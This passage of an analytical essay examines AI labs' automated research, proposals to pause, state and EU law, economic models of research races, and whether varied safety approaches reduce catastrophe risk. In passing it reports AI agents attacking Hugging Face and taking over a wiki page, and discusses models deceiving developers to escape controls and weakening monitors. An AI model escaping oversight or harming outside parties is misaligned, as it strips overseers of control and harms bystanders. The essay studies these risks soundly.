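In September 2026 senior figures at both companies argued that the whole industry was going too fast. Brinsa recounts that Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped for voluntary slowdowns until the industry had shared safety standards. He also wanted the companies' existing frameworks to become compulsory and be enforced by outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies.

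The AI R&D thresholds depend on what AI can do or how fast it is improving, but Pachocki gives a different reason for slowing down. Pachocki expects progress to depend increasingly on how confident developers are in their monitoring, which is becoming less reliable. By this standard, a company might need to slow down because it could no longer tell what its models were doing, even if its research had not accelerated. None of the companies has said how confident it would need to be.

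Making the frameworks compulsory would also be difficult. A government that enforced them as written would hold Anthropic to a doubling, OpenAI to a fivefold pace and Google to "substantially" faster progress. The most ambitious company would have a reason to write the loosest framework. Regulators would have to choose one standard and decide how to measure it at companies that began to speed up in different years.

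### Anthropic's offer and how to check it

Anthropic wrote in its June essay that if developers had systems to verify each other's conduct, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier did the same and could prove it. This is a forecast rather than a promise, and it depends on systems that don't exist.

The essay explains why systems for checking compliance would be hard to build. Well-funded developers in several countries would all have to stop under the same conditions, and agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and the chips it uses have many other purposes. Companies would also have a very strong incentive to cheat, since one that secretly carried on while the others stopped could take the lead. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range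 Nuclear Forces Treaty, the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles, as proof that countries can check each other's compliance. But it adds that such systems, and the trust behind them, took decades to develop.

The essay also distinguishes detecting a violation from verifying that there is none, which is a higher standard. For example, an inspector who checked only Astra in OpenAI's August data would have seen its compute fall by more than half and might have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down. The inspector would have needed the records for every other model too to see that total compute had barely changed.

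Automated research makes the problem worse, because a developer that suspended all its large training runs could still have thousands of agents running small experiments, improving the training code and preparing the next run. Progress might appear to stop, then jump when the pause ended. An agreement that covered only training runs would delay the finished models more than the research behind them. If it covered the research too, inspectors would need to see how the developer used nearly all of its compute. That would take about as much access as METR had at Anthropic, with fewer redactions.

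Anthropic argues that one company could pause immediately but that this "accomplishes much less", because it would change which company leads without giving the rest of the world a way to decide what to do. OpenAI's experience only partly supports this. Its two-week pause didn't lead other companies to stop, but it served its purpose of giving OpenAI time to harden its research environment. A company can therefore fix its own dangerous practices by pausing alone, but can't give society more time unless others pause too.

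### Do the leaders benefit from a slowdown?

Karpf and the critics quoted by cnBeta suspect that calls for a slowdown protect the companies calling for it. This suspicion makes economic sense. If every developer stopped on the same day, the current leaders would keep selling the best models, and a startup whose only plan is to overtake them with self-improving AI would lose its chance.

Who a slowdown holds back depends on its type. A cap on model ability would hold back the leaders first and let everyone else catch up to the cap. A ban on new frontier training by anyone outside an approved group would instead keep others from catching up. Anthropic's proposals, as written, lean toward the first type. Its offer concerns developers at or near the frontier, and its policy says regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary compliance work.

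OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable training in July, which is some evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that the companies don't believe their own warnings. But a company can be worried and still prefer the rules that suit it, so lawmakers should look at who each rule would restrict and spend little effort on motives.

### What the law requires

No law in California, New York or the European Union limits how much AI research a company may automate. The laws there mostly require companies to describe their own precautions.

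California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to dealing with research inside AI companies. It applies to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risks from using its models internally, such as a model getting around human oversight. Each must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but these summaries aren't public.

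The law also requires a company to follow the framework it publishes. This makes voluntary promises in the framework more binding, but the company can later remove them if it publishes the new version with a justification. Anthropic says it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, so California might be unable to enforce the commitments to delay in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* unless Anthropic repeats them in those frameworks.

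SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls also counts, if it does so in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody physically, would qualify. California instead sued OpenAI over the attack in November, arguing that it was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

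New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the Californian law and has the same $500 million revenue threshold, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident instead of 15 days. The shorter deadline could matter for automated research, because a company whose agents work around the clock can do a great deal in 15 days.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the only provision of the three that resembles a duty to stop. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to assess severe risks, including loss of control, throughout a model's life, and to develop or use the model only if they find the risks acceptable. But each company sets its own criteria for "acceptable". The AI Act's duties also apply to models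 on the European market, so it is unclear how far they cover an unreleased model like Anthropic's Model 2.

None of these rules requires a company to publish how much of its research AI does or how fast that research is going. OpenAI has proposed compulsory public tracking of RSI, which would fill this gap. In the meantime, it promises to keep publishing its own figures while protecting security and proprietary information.

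Requiring companies to publish would be a modest step, but it would help with several of the problems above. Outsiders could see that a company's research was accelerating even if the company didn't want to disclose it, and a government would have some basis for choosing a threshold. The requirement's value would depend on whether the law set common measures, such as total research compute, the share of it that agents control, and dated scores for internal models. Companies are least willing to publish these figures, so the law would probably have to let an outside body see them in full and decide what to withhold from the public.

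## Why would companies facing the same uncertainty choose differently?

OpenAI has set a deadline for an automated researcher, Anthropic warns about where the same work could lead, and Google lets agents run experiments but has set no deadline. None of them knows whether automated research will keep speeding itself up or stall. They all want the best models, so it isn't obvious why they would choose differently. Economists have studied the same question for older technologies, such as steel furnaces and newspaper presses, and have several explanations.

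### Different beliefs about whether automation will pay

The simplest explanation is that managers disagree. In 1982 the economist Richard Jensen modelled a firm that doesn't know whether a new technology is profitable. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) describes how the firm starts with a guess at the probability that the technology is good, updates it with each new piece of evidence, and adopts the technology once the probability reaches a threshold.

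Two firms with the same evidence and the same threshold can adopt a technology at different times if they start with different beliefs about it. Suppose each favourable result doubles the odds that the technology is good, each unfavourable result halves them, and both firms adopt once they are 80% confident that it is good. A firm that starts at 50% needs two more favourable results than unfavourable ones, while a firm that starts at 20% needs four more.

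In this model, every firm's beliefs converge on the truth given enough evidence, so the differences should shrink over time, but only if firms see that evidence. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's study, so its rivals have to revise their beliefs mainly from their own results.

Hoppe also reports that a firm that is better at gathering information should demand more confidence before it adopts a new technology, because it learns more by waiting. A study of circuit-board manufacturers likewise found that the more skilled firms were less inclined to adopt early. So a developer with excellent researchers could be slow to automate even if it doesn't doubt that automation works.

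### Waiting to learn, or moving first

*Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) compares the opportunity to make an investment that a firm can't undo to a financial option. Investing uses up the option, so the firm can no longer wait for better information before deciding. This approach is called real options.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 this year. Next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal odds. At 10% interest, the factory's expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now yields a net $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 today. The firm should therefore wait, even though the factory looks profitable, because it can then avoid building if the price falls.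 If the factory cost less than $642, the sales lost by waiting would outweigh that benefit, and the firm should build at once.

The real options argument applies to investments that are hard to reverse, and automating research is only partly hard to reverse. If a developer's agents disappoint, it can use the chips to serve customers instead. It would have more trouble recovering if it had stopped hiring junior researchers, or if its staff no longer understood their own training code. Under real options theory, a developer should therefore use agents widely but be slow to give up human researchers. Google's support for Discovery Loop, Jeff Dean's startup, is close to a textbook option, since Google can invest much more later if the approach works.

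The firm must also be able to wait. Pindyck notes an exception when a market has room for only one firm and a competitor is about to enter. Pachocki describes a similar situation when he says that RSI research is the only way to remain at the frontier.

*On the diffusion of new technology* (1981) analyses two identical firms that can adopt a cost-saving technology. Adoption gets cheaper with time, but whichever firm adopts first takes profits from the other. If both firms must commit to an adoption date in advance, they choose different dates, and the first adopter earns more.

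Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, removed the commitment. Without it, if one firm plans to adopt on the ideal date, the other will adopt the day before, so the first firm moves its own date earlier still. This process, called preemption, continues until going first is so early and expensive that it is worth no more than going second. One firm still adopts well before the other, although they started out identical, so two companies can choose different strategies without differing in any deeper way. The equal payoffs don't carry over to groups of more than two firms. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if a firm gains little enough from going first, both can wait and adopt late.

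In a later model, Hoppe added doubt about whether the technology works and let the second firm learn from the first one's experience. The firms race if success is likely enough, and otherwise each would rather let the other try first. A small change in the odds of success can switch them between racing and waiting. Secrecy should therefore encourage racing, since a company gains less from letting a rival go first if it can't see how the rival's attempt turned out.

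In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, Weeds (2000) found that rivals may wait longer than a firm with no rivals would, because each is afraid of starting the race. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until somebody sprints. Anthropic launched Claude Code eight months before OpenAI's October 2025 announcement, and Google had also used AlphaEvolve to speed up Gemini's training by then, so it is hard to call the announcement the start of the sprint.

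### Different assets

The same investment can be worth more to one firm than to another. Pindyck points out that firms get their opportunities from what they have built up over time, including technical knowledge, reputation and market position. Hoppe cites evidence that smaller electric utilities were slower to adopt new technology, possibly because they had less output to spread the cost over.

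AI developers have very different resources and obligations. Google has its own chips, Meta can rely on advertising revenue, and a startup has no existing customers to keep satisfied. These differences help explain why Google can support several approaches at once and why Recursive Superintelligence has only one.

Differences in assets don't explain the contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic, which have similar businesses and both depend on investors and on other companies' data centres. Assets also change quickly in this industry. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, so the company may be able to afford a bet next year that it can't afford now.

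### When the company behind should gamble

The fourth explanation is that a company's choice depends on whether it is ahead or behind. A football team losing in the last minute will try a long pass that it would not risk while winning. *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader in a research race likewise chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. Choosing between a predictable research path and one with a wider spread of outcomes is called variance choice.

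Suppose one firm leads another by 2 points with one round left. A safe path adds 1 point. A risky path adds 4 points or loses 2 with equal odds, so it also adds 1 on average. The risky path's result depends on whether some idea is true, so if both firms take it, they get the same result.

If both take the same path, the leader stays 2 ahead and wins. If the leader takes the safe path and the laggard takes the risky one, the leader finishes on 3 and the laggard on 4 or −2, so the laggard wins half the time. If the leader takes the risky path and the laggard takes the safe one, the leader finishes on 6 or 0 and the laggard on 1, so the laggard again wins half the time. The table shows the laggard's chance of winning.

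| | Laggard plays safe | Laggard takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays safe** | 0% | 50% |
| **Leader takes the risk** | 50% | 0% |

The laggard wants to take a different path from the leader, and the leader wants to copy the laggard. Neither can settle on one path, because the other would take advantage of it. In equilibrium, where neither firm can do better by changing its own plan, each chooses between the two paths at random with equal odds. They take different paths half the time, and the laggard wins half of those cases, so its chance of winning is a quarter.

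The laggard gains from taking a different path from its rival, not from risk itself, since both paths have the same average. If the firms' luck on the risky path were independent, the laggard could win even when both took it, and its overall chance of winning would rise to a third.

Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, proves a similar result for a race with many rounds. When the two paths are equally promising and the leader is far enough ahead, each firm is equally likely to take either path. When one path is slightly better, the leader takes it more often and the laggard takes it less often, accepting worse odds to be different. The gap therefore tends to grow. But when one path is much better, both firms take it. So if every developer automates its research, it may be because automation looks so much better than the alternative that being different isn't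 worth the worse odds.

The size of the lead matters too. In the example, even a lucky laggard can't catch a leader who is more than 3 points ahead and plays safe. Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, studied a continuous race in which the firms' choices affect the spread of outcomes but not the average. In their model, patient firms play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. Under a further condition, both firms take risks when the race is close, and one soon becomes dominant.

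A laggard may accept a very bad gamble. In the example, the risky path could lose 200 points instead of 2 and the laggard would still take it whenever the leader played safe, because the winner takes everything and losing by 203 is no worse than losing by 2. Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, finds the same in a contest that firms can leave. The laggard gambles, however bad the gamble is, until it falls so far behind that it quits. The leader normally plays safe. But if the risky path is somewhat better on average than the safe one, the leader also takes it when the laggard is about to quit, hoping to end the contest.

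Each firm's choice also depends on whether it can see the other's plan. If the laggard in the example announced its path, the leader would copy it and always win. If the leader announced first, the laggard would choose the other path and win half the time. Whichever firm reveals its plan does worse, so a company in this game should keep its research strategy secret.

Cabral warns that having only two players is an important assumption. In a sailing race between two boats, the leader can copy whatever the other boat does, but a leader with a whole fleet behind it can't copy every boat. Cabral suspects that research races are similar, and frontier AI has at least four serious competitors.

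### Do rivals choose projects that are too similar?

Other papers look at firms that start from equal positions. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, compare the projects that rivals choose with the set that would be best for society. Society uses only the best result, whichever firm finds it, but each firm strongly prefers to find it itself. A firm that leaves a crowded approach for an unusual one makes it more likely that at least one firm succeeds, but part of that benefit goes to its rival. Because each firm ignores that part, rivals choose projects that are too similar.

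This conclusion depends on an assumption that unusual projects cost more. Dasgupta and Maskin note that without it, the firms would choose projects as varied as society would want. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that neither firms nor society prefers correlated projects for their own sake. Letina (2016), in *The road not taken*, found that stronger competition increases the variety of projects, while a merger reduces it.

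Dasgupta and Maskin also show that rivals often take too much risk. Suppose two firms each have a project whose result will be worth between 4 and 5, with every value equally likely, and the firm with the better result keeps its full value. If one firm switches to a project worth between 3 and 6, its expected reward rises by about 0.28 and its rival's falls by about 0.06, so society gains about 0.22. The extra risk is good for society in this case, but the firm would be willing to pay up to 0.28 for it, which is more than society gains. Their finding holds only if the chance of an excellent outcome doesn't fall off too steeply. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee likewise found that the gap between the risk firms choose and the risk that is best for society depends on how lopsided the odds are.

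The methods that AI developers disclose look similar, although companies may be using more unusual ones in private. An unusual approach is also more expensive when a company can hire a competitor's staff, who already know the usual one. This fits Dasgupta and Maskin's assumption.

### Who was ahead when each company committed itself?

OpenAI was slightly ahead on public models in October 2025, when it set its dates, which counts against the explanation that it was gambling because it had fallen behind. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, OpenAI's o3 overtook Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that April, and GPT-5, released in August, scored 150. Google took the lead three weeks after OpenAI's announcement with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored about 154 according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

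OpenAI may have known that it was about to lose the lead. But it announced its plan on a livestream, which is strange in a game where the company that reveals its path does worse. The announcement makes more sense as a way to attract researchers and investors.

Anthropic was behind on the same index from mid-2024 until June 2026, and in that period it handed most of its coding to Claude. Coding agents are not much of a gamble, even for a company that is behind, because they give results quickly and customers pay for them. In June, Claude Fable 5 took first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, the news site ProPakistani reported. Anthropic published its essay about losing control of AI the same month, and Amodei called for the industry to slow down in September.

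A leader in the worked example would want this, because a rule that made both firms take the safe path would raise the leader's chance of winning from 75% to 100%. But Anthropic had warned about the dangers of AI for years while it was behind, so its new position in the race explains the timing of the proposal better than it explains its worry about those dangers.

In March 2026, Musk predicted that Grok would soon build its successors without people. xAI was not obviously behind that month. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites ratings based on people's votes between pairs of answers, in which Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI implies that Anthropic would be expected to win about 53% of votes between the two. OpenAI was last of the four by this measure, five months after leading on Epoch's index.

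These positions also don't last. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader on Epoch's index since February 2024, with a median of about seven weeks at the top. Epoch AI found that no model since GPT-4 has led for much more than three months. OpenAI's programme is meant to run for about two and a half years, or roughly eighteen times the median lead. A company would be foolish to base a plan of that length on whether it was first or third when it started.

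The companies that really were behind don't all fit the theory either. Meta had clearly fallen behind by 2025, but it spent heavily on chips and staff instead of announcing a date for automated research. Meta expects to do well even if it loses the race, which gives it much less reason to gamble, so its assets seem to matter more than its position.

The startups are the best example of companies gambling because they are behind. Recursive Superintelligence can't outspend Google on ordinary training, so its most plausible way to win is a method that will probably fail but might put it ahead of everyone. However, venture investors choose companies that take this kind of long shot, so funded startups would bet on risky methods even if no founder ever thought about who was ahead.

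Amodei's January estimate for autonomous AI development was earlier than OpenAI's deadline, so doubt that automation would work can't be why Anthropic set no target. The two companies may disagree about how dangerous success would be, but Jensen's model is about profit and doesn't include danger.

The best explanation for the large developers' differences seems to be that they share a strategy but are at different stages of it. A report by The Information in October 2025 said the automated researcher had long been "the holy grail for companies like OpenAI". Companies normally adopt new technologies at different times. Hoppe gives the example of a much better steel furnace, invented in 1949, which no major US producer adopted until 1964. It accounted for 12% of US steel capacity in 1968 and about 80% in 1980. In 1968, steelmakers would have seemed to have opposite strategies, when most of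 them were adopting the same technology at different times. AI companies are moving much faster. By October, Google was reporting a share of AI-written code close to Anthropic's in May.

Companies in a close race may behave in much the same way, since Anderson and Cabral find that both firms may take risks when neither is far ahead. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the companies share a strategy or are taking the same gamble.

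### What evidence would tell the explanations apart

If developers are taking risks because the race is close, a developer that pulled well ahead should return to safer methods. If they automate because it is profitable, the leader should keep automating at least as fast. Judging by public models, no company has had a long enough lead since 2024 to test this.

The frequent changes of leader allow a test of variance choice. Companies that respond to their position should put more compute into unusual, long-shot research after losing the lead and less after regaining it. If the split stays the same through several changes, position isn't the cause. Internal forecasts made before a decision would be better evidence. If they showed that a company chose a path it expected to do *worse* on average, that would strongly suggest a gamble, because the other explanations assume that automation is worth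 the money. A company could also make such a choice for other reasons, such as safety, so researchers would need to see its reasoning as well as the forecast.

Timing would help distinguish learning from preemption. A company waiting for information should react to news about whether automation works, such as METR's estimate for Anthropic or the poor scores on InnovationEval, even if no rival has moved. A company that fears preemption should speed up when a rival does, even without new evidence that automation works. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, so outsiders could check whether either company advertises more automation jobs after one kind of news than after the other, although postings are a weak measure of spending.

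If different assets explain the companies' choices, those choices would shift as their supply of chips and money changed. Google might cut the compute its agents use for experiments after Alphabet's share price fell, or Anthropic might expand its agents' compute after a large purchase of chips, even if neither company's beliefs or position in the race had changed. Nearly all of these tests require data on the share of research compute that agents control over time, which no developer has published.

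## Does a mix of strategies lower the chance of a catastrophe?

Whether a mix of strategies lowers the chance of a catastrophe depends on how many AI developers have to fail before the harm becomes catastrophic. The case for variety is that it acts as insurance, which is why a farmer avoids planting one crop in every field. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) applies this argument to AI and warns that a handful of similar models may have the same blind spots. But *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that the comparison with farming doesn't by itself show that uniformity among algorithms is bad.

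### Trying several routes at once

The best argument for variety comes from military research planning. Nelson (1959) concluded in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* that the US Air Force should run competing projects when it wanted a large advance, didn't know which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the finished system.

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells Nelson's 1961 example about fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of being a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish, and a 60% chance of being a poor one, which takes another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the Air Force can expect to spend $90 million and wait 58 months. With two, it can expect to spend $88 million and wait 50.8 months, because the chance that both designs are poor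 is only 36%.

Experts are also bad at predicting which approach will work best. The US atomic bomb project began with five ways of producing the material for the bomb and carried four of them into production. According to Scherer, people's ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 they thought centrifuges were among the best options, but eleven months later they cancelled the centrifuge plant. If all AI developers settled on one approach to alignment today, they could easily be just as wrong.

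When developers supervise their AI agents in different ways, outsiders can also compare the results to see which ways work better. This requires companies to report incidents by the same rules, though, and because serious incidents are rare, a useful comparison could take years.

The comparison with military research fails in two ways. The Air Force saw every test result and could choose the best aircraft, while AI developers keep many of their results from one another. A poor prototype cost the Air Force $10 million of its own money, while a failure in automated research could harm people who never agreed to the experiment. Nelson's argument is therefore a good reason to look for safe methods in several places, but a much weaker reason to have several companies run dangerous systems.

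Scherer also criticises Nelson for not considering trying designs one after another. If the Air Force built up to three prototypes in sequence and dropped each poor design before starting the next, the expected cost would fall to $80.4 million, but the wait would rise to 65.7 months. AI developers already work partly in sequence because they are at different stages of automation, and the later ones could learn from the earlier ones' accidents. That works only if the accidents are survivable and the companies disclose them. OpenAI failed to disclose that its agents had taken over a German wiki page.

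### How many failures does a catastrophe need?

Suppose that each of four developers has a 5% chance of a disastrous failure over some period. (The 5% is only an illustration.) If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 18.5\%$$

and the chance that all four developers fail is 0.05⁴, or about 0.0006%. If the failures are perfectly correlated, either everybody fails or nobody does, and both chances are 5%.

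| Failures needed for a catastrophe | Chance if developers are independent | Chance if they are perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 5% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 5% |

Independence doesn't change the average number of failures, which is 0.2 in both columns. When failures are independent, the developers rarely fail together, but it is much more likely that at least one of them fails.

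A single developer's failure could cause a catastrophe if its system escaped control and nobody could stop it. OpenAI's agents harmed an outside company when they attacked Hugging Face in July, and no other developer had to make a mistake for that to happen. If the harm came from society's dependence on AI, several developers would have to fail. A hospital that found a dangerous flaw in its model could switch to another company's model, unless that one had the same flaw.

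A third possibility is that working systems contain the failed one, as Pachocki hopes defensive AI will do. Suppose that whenever at least one developer's systems still work, they stop the disaster with probability *k*. On the same numbers, the chance of a catastrophe with four independent developers is then about 18.5% × (1 − *k*). With four perfectly correlated developers it stays at 5%, because they all fail together and leave no working systems to help. Four independent developers are therefore safer than four identical ones only if *k* is above about 73%. Nobody has a good estimate of *k*, and it is probably lowest when the failed system belongs to the company with the strongest models.

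Developers can also differ in how careful they are, which isn't the same as being independent. Two developers with a 1% chance of failure each and two with a 9% chance have the same average as four with 5%, but the chance that at least one fails is 18.8%, slightly higher than for the four with 5%. A cautious company lowers the total risk by being less likely to fail itself, but its caution doesn't make a careless company any safer.

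### Weakest links and best shots

Economists call the two extreme cases "weakest-link" and "best-shot". Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied both for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. In a weakest-link case, the amount available to the community equals the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. In a best-shot case, it equals the largest contribution, as when anybody's effort might win one great prize.

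AI safety includes both weakest-link and best-shot problems. Keeping dangerous systems under control is close to a weakest-link problem if one escape is enough for a catastrophe. Finding a reliable alignment method is closer to a best-shot problem, because everyone could use the method once one company published it. If four research teams each have an independent 5% chance of finding such a method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18.5%. The teams should be as different from one another as possible, so that they are less likely to all fail for the same reason.

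Hirshleifer compared both cases with the usual one, in which contributions add up and people tend to give too little. The shortfall is much smaller in the weakest-link case and larger in the best-shot case, because someone who neglects a link of the chain suffers from the result, while someone who skips the search for the prize can hope that another person will find it. If the same reasoning applies to AI, companies will neglect alignment research that anyone could use more than they neglect their own security. This prediction may be too gloomy, because a company that learns to make its models do what people intend can also sell better products.

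Strictly speaking, controlling dangerous systems isn't a weakest-link problem either. If three of the four developers cut their risk from 5% to 1% and the fourth does nothing, the chance of at least one failure falls from 18.5% to 7.8%, whereas under a strict weakest-link rule it wouldn't fall at all. But the fourth developer then accounts for more than 60% of the remaining risk, so further effort by the other three soon brings little benefit.

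### When the most optimistic developer decides

A developer can also cause a disaster by making a bad decision on purpose, for example to let AI systems build their successors without people. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a group in which any member can take such a step alone. All the members want what is best for everyone, but each has to estimate whether the step would do more good than harm. If the step is in fact harmful, and each of *N* members has a probability *p* of mistakenly judging it to be good, then the chance that somebody takes it is

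$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

The formula is the same as for accidents, but the chance of an error can be much higher. In one of the paper's examples, the true value of the step is −1, and the members' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each member then has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the step worthwhile. With four members, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 49.9%.

Greater variety of opinion makes this worse, because the most optimistic member decides. If the errors were twice as large, *p* would be about 31%, and a group of four would go ahead 77% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues propose that each member should be more cautious the more others could act. In their model, a member of a group of four should act only if it estimates the value at more than 1, whereas somebody acting alone needs only a positive estimate.

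The formula also applies when any member of a group can *block* something. A joint pause in AI research might need all four developers to take part. If each had a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the pause would fail 34% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good. This is the weakest part of the comparison with AI companies, because a company that expects to profit may go ahead even if it thinks the step is bad for the world. The formula could therefore understate the danger. On the other hand, it assumes independent errors, and AI developers form their opinions from many of the same studies. This makes it less likely that one developer is far more optimistic than the rest, but more likely that they all make the same mistake.

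*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice. This is a fair objection to a general rule. When a step is good, it helps that several people can take it, as when one company discloses a danger that the others would prefer to keep quiet. The objection is much weaker for a step that nobody can undo, because past cases in which people recovered from their mistakes are weak evidence about one in which they couldn't.

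### Banks that protect themselves in the same way

So far, we have held each developer's own risk at 5%. In practice, the precautions that make a developer safer may also make it more like its rivals, a problem that economists who study banks know well.

Imagine two banks and two kinds of loan. The loss on each kind is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, independently of the other, and a bank fails if it loses more than 80. If each bank specialises in a different kind of loan, each fails 20% of the time, and both fail 4% of the time. If instead both banks split their money equally between the two kinds, each fails only 8% of the time, because a better result on one kind often offsets a bad result on the other. But the banks now hold the same mix of loans, so whenever one fails the other does too, and the chance that both fail rises from 4% to 8%.

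Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, shows that diversification can make each bank safer but a system-wide crisis more likely. If such a crisis brings extra costs, banks should not diversify fully. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, suggest that regulators could encourage banks to diversify differently from one another.

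If AI developers all adopted the same precautions, with the same monitoring, tests and outside reviewer, each company would be safer, but one unexpected weakness could make the precautions fail at every company at once. Chain-of-thought monitoring, which OpenAI already finds less reliable than it was, is a plausible source of such a weakness.

The bank example also shows why it would be a mistake to make developers differ for the sake of it. When both banks diversify, the chance that at least one fails drops from 36% to 8%. Diversifying is better overall unless both banks failing would do more than eight times the damage of one failing. Financial regulators worry most about many banks failing together because an economy can usually survive the loss of one. If losing control of one AI system could be a catastrophe, the common package is clearly better.

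Another difference is that a bank has to sell one asset to buy another, while a developer can often add a precaution without giving one up. Beale and colleagues' suggestion therefore works better for AI than for banks. All developers could adopt the precautions that seem best, and each could then add some that the others don't use.

### Do different companies' models make the same mistakes?

AI companies have had too few disasters to measure how strongly disasters are correlated. The nearest evidence is about the models' errors, and it has grown a lot since 2025.

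*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another set, with more answers to choose from, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but more accurate models had more correlated errors even when different companies had built them. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

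Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar ability from other developers. They also found that models grading other models gave higher marks to those that made similar mistakes to their own, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. So a developer that checks its agents with another company's model gets a less independent check than it might expect.

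Similarity also matters when a weak model supervises a stronger one, which is the problem Anthropic gave its agents in April. Goel and colleagues found that the strong model gained more when the two models differed more, because each had knowledge that the other lacked. If models keep becoming more alike, this kind of supervision may become less useful.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) is the strongest challenge to these results. It argues that earlier researchers ignored how hard each question was. Suppose that two unrelated models each get 90% of the easy questions right and 30% of the hard ones, and that half the questions are hard. Each model is right 60% of the time overall, so a calculation that ignores difficulty predicts that both will be right or both wrong on 52% of the questions. The true figure is 70%, because both models do well on the easy questions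 and badly on the hard ones. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty, including how tempting each wrong answer was, most of the extra agreement in data that Kim and colleagues had used disappeared, and in some cases agreement was slightly lower than predicted.

But a second experiment by the same researchers makes their first one harder to interpret. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models didn't seem to be correlated, and the correlation appeared only as they added models from other companies. If all the models in a sample share a weakness, the questions that expose it just look difficult. Jo and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models are independent or so similar that the method can't detect the correlation.

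This dispute matters less for the risk of catastrophe than it seems to. If every developer fails to notice a deceptive model because such models are hard to detect, they still all fail at the same time. The cause does affect the remedy, because more varied methods could fix a shared blind spot but may do little about a problem that is hard for everybody.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied decisions instead of exam answers. They gave seven models 64 trading situations and removed the part of each decision that was a sensible response to a wrong price. What remained was correlated between models, and more strongly so between the more capable ones. If each model's remaining error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two models is ρ, then the average error of *N* models has variance

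$$\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\sigma^2$$

Adding models shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. In their data, the second term was about half the variance of a single model. Four models would therefore reduce the variance by roughly 40%, compared with 75% if the models' errors were independent.

The correlation wasn't always harmful. In simulated markets, AI traders with accurate information kept prices closer to their true value. But when every trader received the same false commentary, claiming that the asset was overvalued by 25–30%, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. Ross and colleagues found no clear effect of sharing a provider. With only seven models, though, they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Kim and colleagues found.

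These studies are evidence against the assumption that a model from a different company will make different mistakes. None of them is about a company losing control of an AI system, and that risk also depends on the company's security, staff and managers.

### Shared tools, staff and evaluators

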